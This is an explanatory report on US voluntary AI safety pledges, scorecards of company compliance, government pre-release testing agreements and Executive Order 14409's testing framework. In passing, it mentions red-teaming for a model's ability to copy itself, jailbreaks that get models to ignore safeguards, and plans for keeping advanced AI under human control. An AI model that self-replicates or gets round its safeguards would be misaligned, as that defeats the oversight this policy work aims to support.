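# Industry participation in voluntary AI safety commitments and standard-setting consortia in the United States

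## What voluntary commitments, standards and consortia are in the United States

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States make voluntary safety commitments and join standard-setting consortia, through which they negotiate and help write the safety rules they follow. These rules serve much of the purpose that licensing laws and regulators serve for medicines or aircraft. Congress has not required developers to submit their models for government testing before release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July report from the Congressional Research Service, still listed such a requirement as an option for lawmakers.

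The federal approach has rested largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with companies, and powers that agencies already hold. Companies' participation is usually voluntary, but the government can sometimes use those powers to compel them. The Congressional Research Service mentions, for example, that the administration required Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

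### Five instruments

Pledges, agreements and standards differ in who drafts them, who can take part and what happens to a company that does not comply, although people tend to conflate them in public debate.

| Instrument | Who writes the text | Who may join | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The White House and the companies | Companies that the White House invites | Bad publicity, possibly a deception case |
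| Testing agreement | One developer and a government center | A developer that reaches terms with the center | Whatever the agreement provides; no bar on releasing the model |
| Government-convened consortium | A federal agency, with members' contributions | Organizations that accept the agency's terms | No penalty for ignoring the resulting guidance |
| Company-run consortium | The member companies | Companies that meet the members' criteria | Whatever the members decide |
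| Consensus standard | Committees of a standards body | Any interested party | Nothing, unless a law, regulation or contract requires the standard |

A public pledge is the quickest of these to produce. On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced eight promises on safety, security and trust by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also announced a coming executive order and an effort to pass bipartisan legislation. The companies intended their promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According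 to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord creates no regulatory requirement now but allows that codifying its measures may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding.

Breaking a pledge may still have legal consequences. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, points to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission had already treated some companies' failure to keep public promises as a violation. Enforcement would depend on the commission choosing to bring a case and on the promise being specific enough to show that the company broke it. A promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks would be much harder to litigate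 than a promise to test a model before release, because a company either ran the tests or did not.

A testing agreement binds one developer and one government office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and gained access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day). Outsiders therefore have little means of checking whether a developer has kept to its agreement. Developers also face no legal penalty for staying out. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), called for a wider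 voluntary testing framework and ruled out using the section on that framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

In a government-convened consortium, an agency brings companies, universities and nonprofits together to work on measurement and guidance. NIST set up the main one for AI in 2024. It works through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract a federal laboratory uses to work with outside parties. Congress has promoted these contracts to help American businesses bring products to market faster. That purpose gives the laboratory no authority over its partners, so CRADAs are an odd tool for oversight. NIST now describes the consortium's focus as AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

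Companies can also form consortia on their own. Five days after the July 2023 announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that shares safety information and publishes common practices. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, took the launch as a sign that the pledges had some weight, since the companies had promised to share such information. They also noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the pledge but were not among the founders.

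The term "consensus standard" has a stricter meaning than its everyday sense suggests. The federal definition is in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), an instruction from the White House budget office to agencies. The body that writes the standard must have:

- openness to interested parties, without discrimination
- a balance of interests, with no single one dominating the decisions
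- due process, including notice of meetings, time to review drafts and a fair way of resolving conflicting views
- an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints
- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity

A document that only frontier developers have approved would therefore fail the balance requirement, however good its contents. The Office of Management and Budget's definition of a standard also excludes institutional codes of ethics, but it includes test methods and "related management systems practices". A company's published AI principles are therefore not a standard, though a procedure for testing a model, or for organizing the team that tests it, could be.

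### Why agencies prefer private standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* required US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may decline to do so if this would conflict with other law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then explain why to the Office of Management and Budget. The Act turned an existing policy into law. Circular A-119 told agencies as early as 1993 to rely on voluntary standards whenever that was feasible and lawful, according to a standards portal run by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

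The current Circular contrasts consensus standards with a "government-unique standard", which the government develops for its own regulations, purchases or programs. An agency that chooses a government-unique standard over a consensus standard has to file a report. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) continues a yearly count that began in 1997. But the exception for "impractical" consensus standards is broad, covering any that would fail to serve the agency's needs or would be less useful than another standard.

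The rules for cases where no suitable consensus standard exists are more important for a young technology. The agency may then write its own standard, ask a standards organization to develop one, or adopt a suitable one from elsewhere. Where a consensus standard exists but would not work, the Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to consider other standards before using a government-unique one, provided that these meet the agency's needs, bring good technical and economic results, and are already widely used in the marketplace. So a practice that developers agree on among themselves could enter federal rules without passing the five tests, if enough of the market had adopted it first. The Circular also gives agencies grounds for refusing a standard. They should weigh how well it protects public health and safety, how far its development met the tests of openness and balance, and whether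 fees or other barriers kept out small companies and public interest groups.

The Circular also says agencies should favor performance standards, which state a required result and leave the method open. This suits industry, but it requires a way to measure the result, and measuring AI models is itself a field of research. The Circular is neutral on who checks compliance, ranking certification by an independent party no higher than a supplier's own declaration that its product conforms.

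All these duties fall on agencies. Companies do not have to write consensus standards, and they do not have to follow one until an agency puts it into a regulation, a purchase or a program. Purchasing may matter sooner than regulation because the government is a large customer for AI. NIST lists a memorandum between its AI center and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. Under the memorandum, the center supports the evaluation of AI during procurement.

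### NIST and a center with three names

NIST, the national measurement institute, was founded in 1901. The 1995 Act made it responsible for coordinating government and private-sector work on technical standards. According to ANSI, NIST advises other agencies on standards but has no control over what they do with them. It has even less power over companies. It writes guidance and measurement methods, but it cannot fine a developer, inspect one without its consent or block a product's release.

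The NIST office that deals with advanced AI began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the government announced the institute at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and its initial budget was $10 million. The companies whose models it tests spend far more.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. It stayed within NIST, and the Department of Commerce tasked it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

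The present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), uses the vocabulary of an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This is a change of label and does not mean that the center works only on machines smarter than people. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the new term had no legal definition when Trump signed the order, and that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one.

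NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and works with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards. It also still has the task, given in 2025, of resisting foreign regulation. This small office thus defends the interests abroad of the same companies whose models it examines, and a critic could fairly ask how compatible those two jobs are.

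The center's place in the government is also unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to that report, Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage the center. Bill text published by the House Science Committee (2026) in June would define the center's duties in law and let the commerce secretary study whether to make it a separate agency within the department.

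### Timeline

- July 21, 2023: Seven companies make the first White House commitments; by July 2024 there are 16 signers.
- July 26, 2023: Four developers launch the Frontier Model Forum.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which places some binding duties on developers.
- November 2023: The government announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- February 2024: NIST convenes its AI safety consortium.
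- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the institute.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump rescinds Order 14110 on his first day back in office.
- June 2025: The institute becomes CAISI.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies and Trump sign the Accord.
- By October 12, 2026: CAISI has become CAISSI.

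The Congressional Research Service sees some continuity between the two main orders, since certain tasks in Order 14409 resemble tasks in the order that Trump rescinded. It also says the focus appears to have shifted from safety, meaning making AI act in line with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

### The companies and what they sell

"Industry" here covers companies that make money in different ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI mainly sell access to their models. Google sells models too, rents out computing power through its cloud business, and designs its own AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft run the other two large American clouds, where customers can use models from several developers. Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry uses to train its models. Meta makes most of its money from advertising.

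The same rule therefore burdens these companies to different degrees. Under Order 14409, the government might have a model for up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners do. A month can be a good part of the lead that a company selling models has over a rival, but the wait matters less to Nvidia, which has already sold the chips by then. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the second version of that year's pledge, went to a wider group of companies in September and acknowledged that responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing AI.

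Early on, the companies were most sharply divided over releasing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. In 2023 Meta let users download some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signers were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. In the July commitments, companies said they would release weights "only when intended", without detailing how a company should decide. Ee and O'Brien found the lack of consensus unsurprising and noted business incentives on both sides.

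The list of signers has also changed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord in 2026. Amazon and Microsoft did not, though both were among the first seven companies to make commitments in 2023.

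## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

Companies signed the 2023 White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on July 21, 2023. The White House (2023) announced eight more signers on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House (2024) announced on July 26, 2024, that Apple had also signed.

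The second round made the group more mixed. The first seven companies all built large general-purpose models, whereas Palantir mainly sells data-analysis software and Scale AI prepares data and runs tests for other developers. All 16 nevertheless signed essentially the same eight commitments:

1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.
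2. Share information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for developing shared standards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders for reporting flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar mechanisms to show which audio and images are AI-generated.
6. Publish reports on each significant new model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
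7. Prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

The second commitment links the pledge to the consortia because the companies promised to "develop, advance, and adopt" shared standards, such as NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

The first commitment, on red-teaming, is the most detailed. The White House text lists five areas to test: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools and physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. But it sets no result that a model must achieve. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not said how red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or only an earlier one. A company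 could find a serious danger, publish the finding, release the model anyway and still technically meet all eight commitments.

### Which models the promises covered

The July text's promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any new system no more capable than GPT-4. Most of the companies that joined in September could have released models for years without the pledge covering any of them.

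In September the White House changed the point of comparison from the industry frontier to the company's own most advanced model. IBM's Granite 3.0, a family of small models from late 2024, was well short of the industry frontier, so the July wording would not have covered it, but the September wording would if Granite 3.0 was more powerful than IBM's earlier models, as a new flagship normally is.

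The September wording can also be narrower than the July wording. If a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use and releases a weaker one that still beats everything on the market, the July text covers the release because it compares new models with "currently released models". The September text compares them with the best model the company has "produced", so, read literally, it does not cover the release. Few people would have worried about this in 2023, but leading developers now have stronger models than the ones they sell.

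The September text also loosened some of the promises. Companies had to give attention to the five testing areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their testing and information sharing became subject to privacy law and contractual obligations. These allowances are reasonable for a company that makes image software, but they give any signer more room to decide what the pledge requires. It is unclear from the September text whether the first seven signers moved to the new wording.

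### The first anniversary

The commitments had no reporting schedule and no one to check compliance, so journalists and independent researchers did the first reviews. MIT Technology Review published one in July 2024. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the magazine found some welcome progress on red-teaming and watermarks but could not establish what the commitments themselves had changed.

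Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same month, was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed developers' safety work, told the publication that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to find flaws, but their programs excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The fourth commitment was worded so loosely that these programs arguably still complied.

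He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Readers of the pledge could disagree about whether that was an acceptable substitute, and no one was responsible for deciding.

### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

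The most thorough assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2025), broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. It scored all 16 signers on every indicator. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

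The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. They then used an AI search tool to find more and reviewed the results themselves. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and had to supply a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, although two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because companies earned about half of all the points. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording.

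OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had had more than 15 months. The average was 53%. Scores varied even more between commitments than the overall figures suggest:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
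| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 17% (23% in the detailed tables) |

The two average scores for weight security differ because the paper by Wang and colleagues scores Palantir in two ways. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and the introduction lists Palantir among the 11. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23%. Either way, no company that trains frontier models earned all three points.

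The companies scored almost the same on some indicators. Every signer reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Every signer also earned the point for joining a forum on shared standards, because all 16 belonged to the NIST consortium. Yet the researchers found no evidence that companies passed non-public information to the government through that consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and they did so through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

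The six highest scorers were the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because membership was the evidence for two of the 30 indicators. Without those two, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30. Resources may explain some of the rest, since the members were among the largest or best-funded developers and had staff to write the reports that earned points. The July 2023 signers also scored higher than the September ones (69% against 45%), but Inflection, a July signer outside the forum, scored 37%.

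### How one score came about

To assess Anthropic on model weight security, for example, the researchers made each of the commitment's three concrete duties into an indicator with its own test.

| Indicator | What the company had to show | What Anthropic had published | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices | Controls that protect the weights themselves, beyond general good practice | Controls requiring two people to act together, and secure software development, with the aim of protecting weights | 1 |
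| Insider threat detection | A program covering its models or AI services | A safety policy indicating that an insider risk program exists | 1 |
| Limited access | Access to the weights only for staff whose role requires it | A description of access management tools that did not specifically mention weights | 0 |

Anthropic scored two out of three points (67%) on the commitment and 24 out of 30 (80%) overall.

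Anthropic's missing point probably reflects how it worded a document more than who could access its weights. The researchers also seem to have been stricter with some companies than with others. Google earned the access point for stating that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes, and the justification in the appendix does not mention weights. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure and received no point. The commitment has only three indicators, so one such judgment changes a company's score by 33 percentage points.

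### What the scores can support

The study measured disclosure, which companies had promised in only the sixth of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero on weight security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the pledges were public and prominent, that companies had spoken in favor of transparency, and that each company controls its score by choosing what to publish. They also accept that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it. But at least one company had met each security indicator, which suggests to them that the others could disclose more without harm.

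That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it does not make a low score evidence of a broken promise, and a company can also score high despite poor conduct. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming. According to a Washington Post story that Transformer cited, the company had rushed through internal testing of its GPT-4o model in a single week. The researchers scored a later model, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but a yes-or-no indicator of whether testing took place would give a hurried test the same score as a thorough one. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

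The two reviews disagree about whether OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman said in July 2024 that the program excluded them. Wang and colleagues awarded OpenAI the point because, by their reading, it had expanded the program to include them. OpenAI may have changed its rules between the two reviews, but Wang and colleagues cite a page from 2023.

The researchers also scored this commitment more strictly than its wording requires. Companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for flaws in their AI systems "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", but the researchers made the two options separate indicators. Google, Meta, Amazon, Adobe and Inflection each chose one option and got half marks, although they had done what they promised. If either option earned full credit, the average would be 50% rather than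 34%.

Some commitments also did not apply to all the companies that signed them. Half of the signers had flagship products that did not generate audio or images, and the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking by default. This largely explains the 92% average for watermarking, though the other half still averaged 84%. Companies received 36 of the 256 points in the tables for duties that did not apply to them. Excluding those cases lowers the overall score from 53% to about 50%, but Palantir's falls from 47% to 30%. The zeros for weight security also need careful interpretation. The promise covered only unreleased weights, and anyone could download the weights of Meta's flagship model, so Meta only had to protect them before release.

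The largest gap in the evidence is what companies would have done without the pledge, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of developers that did not sign. Companies had commercial reasons to test their products and describe what the products could do, and from October 2023 they also faced President Biden's executive order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signers did better because their business practices already suited the commitments. If so, the pledge partly recorded existing habits. It may still have made those habits harder to drop, but the scores are not enough to confirm that.

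The researchers make three recommendations. Governments should word commitments precisely, stating a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They should tailor commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain, as a separate 2024 White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse did by giving companies such as Meta and Microsoft different duties according to the platforms they run. Governments should also require public verification, for example by having each company report after six months on what it has done for each promise and whether the promise changed its behavior. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. The company is assessing itself, but outsiders can use the page to see which claims to check.

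The third recommendation seems the most valuable. Vague promises can become clearer over time if companies have to explain publicly how they interpret them, but even precise promises do not help much if nobody outside the companies can see evidence of whether they were kept.

### The Seoul commitments and the 2026 scorecards

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All of these except xAI had already signed the White House pledge. The Seoul signers promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and at what thresholds they would act. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

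This promise tied test results to a decision, which addressed the omission Ee and O'Brien had noticed in 2023. But each company would set its own thresholds, and the promise was as voluntary as the earlier one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best recent evidence on how American companies have carried this out. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the scorecard in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each company's score, out of 4, is the average of their grades. The index covers five of the nine American signers, all of which have met the most basic Seoul promise by publishing safety frameworks, and have since updated them. The reviewers were much less impressed by what the frameworks would require companies to do.

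| Company | Place in the index | Weakness in its safety framework or governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, 2.66 (C+) | Qualitative thresholds; weaker pause commitments |
| OpenAI | 2nd, 2.28 (C) | Leaders can override the internal safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd, 2.01 (C) | Unclear which body could halt a release independently of executives |
| Meta | 4th | No system for auditing the framework |
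| xAI | 7th, 0.65 (F) | No procedure linking a crossed threshold to release decisions |

The numerical scores for the top three come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and xAI's from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. xAI's weakness concerns a central part of the Seoul promise, because a threshold has no practical effect if crossing it has no consequence for release. The pledge does not deserve all the credit for the frameworks, since the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were publishing fuller ones as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

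No company scored above C- for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under human control. The reviewers acknowledged companies' research on understanding and monitoring models but objected that detecting problems does not prevent them.

The index has similar limits to the earlier study, and some of its own. Its graders relied mainly on public material and a voluntary survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine companies completed the survey, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not respond. The three companies with failing grades were all among those four, and may be the least safe, the least communicative, or both. The graders also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

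Axios notes that several of the graders are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that the grading approach penalizes open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That might explain a low mark for safeguards, but it is a weaker defense for having no published safety framework, because a company can write one whether or not it releases its weights.

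The institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure" by making companies easy to compare. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, citing the number of companies that took part. But five companies had also answered for the previous edition, in December 2025, which covered only eight, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the first three places in both editions, with grades of C+ or C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and its grade dropped from a D to an F.

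Another kind of scorecard tests the models instead of reviewing companies' paperwork. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on December 2 that a new tracker had found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst. Such testing comes closer to measuring conduct, but it cannot replace the other scorecards because a model's behavior in a test does not show whether its developer protects the weights or would hold back a dangerous release.

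### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic, which has had the top overall grade in the index, is the clearest case of a leading developer withdrawing a safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its models approached specified danger thresholds, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in the policy's third version.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The argument for this condition is that a developer that stops alone gives up its position to rivals who may be less careful, and does little to protect the public because the dangerous technology arrives almost as soon.

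That reasoning has some force, but competition was intense when the companies made these promises, which were valuable because they committed companies to hold back despite that pressure. If every developer waits for the others to stop, none will. The reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and said they had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, welcomed recent gestures by chief executives toward a coordinated pause, which would address the concern about rivals, but he thought companies were still understating the urgency.

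Anthropic's change did not break the 2023 commitments, because none of the eight mentions pausing. It is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its thresholds. But a company can revise its thresholds before a model reaches them, without any outside body's approval. Axios took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

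Criticism of Anthropic sharpened on November 18, 2026, the day before the company went public, when a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision on pausing. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

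## Voluntary government testing of models before release

Government testers can examine the model itself, sometimes before anyone outside the company has used it, while the scorecards depend largely on what companies choose to publish. Developers give the testers access under agreements with the Commerce Department's AI center. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 called for a second arrangement, led by security agencies and the Treasury.

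### The agreements with the Commerce Department

The August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding. They gave the US AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

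The center, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST also disclosed in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center had renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identified the renegotiated partnerships as those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

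NIST's two announcements together name five developers. Neither mentions Meta or Amazon, which also trains its own models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that on June 24, 2026, the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review.

The announcements summarize the agreements but do not include their text. They do not specify how many days testers get, whether a company can withdraw, or whether it must tell the center about every model that might qualify. The 2024 phrase "major new models" could cover every flagship model or only a few, depending on who decides what is major.

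### What happens in a test

Developers frequently give the center a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what an attacker could get from the model if its safeguards failed. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a test of the finished product could miss that ability. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need the version that customers will use.

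Evaluators from across the government may take part. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that the center convenes to study AI's effects on national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so evaluators can use questions that would be dangerous to publish.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST did not say how many took place before release, which models they covered or how often the results delayed a launch.

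The company gets the findings and decides what to do about them. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that the center had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security problems in their systems. Both companies then published blog posts describing specific improvements they had made as a result. These posts are the best public evidence that the testing changes products, but they are selective, because a company would have little reason to write about a finding it ignored.

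### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Under the agreements, the center is the companies' main contact in the government. The order gives it a smaller role. Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The order gave these agencies 60 days to do so. NIST, the center's parent, is only one of several offices they consult.

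The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it also scored above the cyber threshold, although the center can test for biological risks under its own agreements.

The order gives the decisive role to the NSA's director but is ambiguous about what the director decides. It directs the agencies to determine the threshold for designating a model and adds that the director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the threshold. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, interprets it as the final decision on which models qualify, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, thinks it covers both.

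The framework has three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building meets the definition. They can give the government access to covered models, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. And they can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

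### When the 30 days fall

Under the order, developers would give the government access to a model for at most 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is also a trusted partner. Many summaries of the order place the 30 days later, before the model's public release. The Congressional Research Service's summary follows the order's text, though it later refers more loosely to testing "before public release".

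If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on March 31 and to the public on June 1, the government's access would start on March 1 at the earliest, three months before the public launch. If the banks and the public were to get the model on the same day, the two readings would give the same result. The order sets no minimum interval between the partners' access and the public's, and it does not cover a developer that has no trusted partners and releases directly to the public.

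Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the order's terms, unless the framework requires more. An earlier draft had a much longer window, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) stops an agency from citing the testing framework as its authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the agency could still rely on a different law. Section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies already hold by statute and states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer that thought the government was running a licensing system in practice therefore could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

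### The unpublished framework

The White House told reporters on August 3, 2026, that the framework was finished. An official said the agencies had met their August 1 deadline and were discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The announcement also left unanswered the main questions that *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed just before: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the framework was truly voluntary.

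On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four federal offices for the document's full text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by one of the nonprofit's lawyers, describes the responses. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The White House science office said it could not accept requests as attachments and asked El-Mallawany to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau had not acknowledged the request by September 1, when she signed the statement in support of a lawsuit against all four offices.

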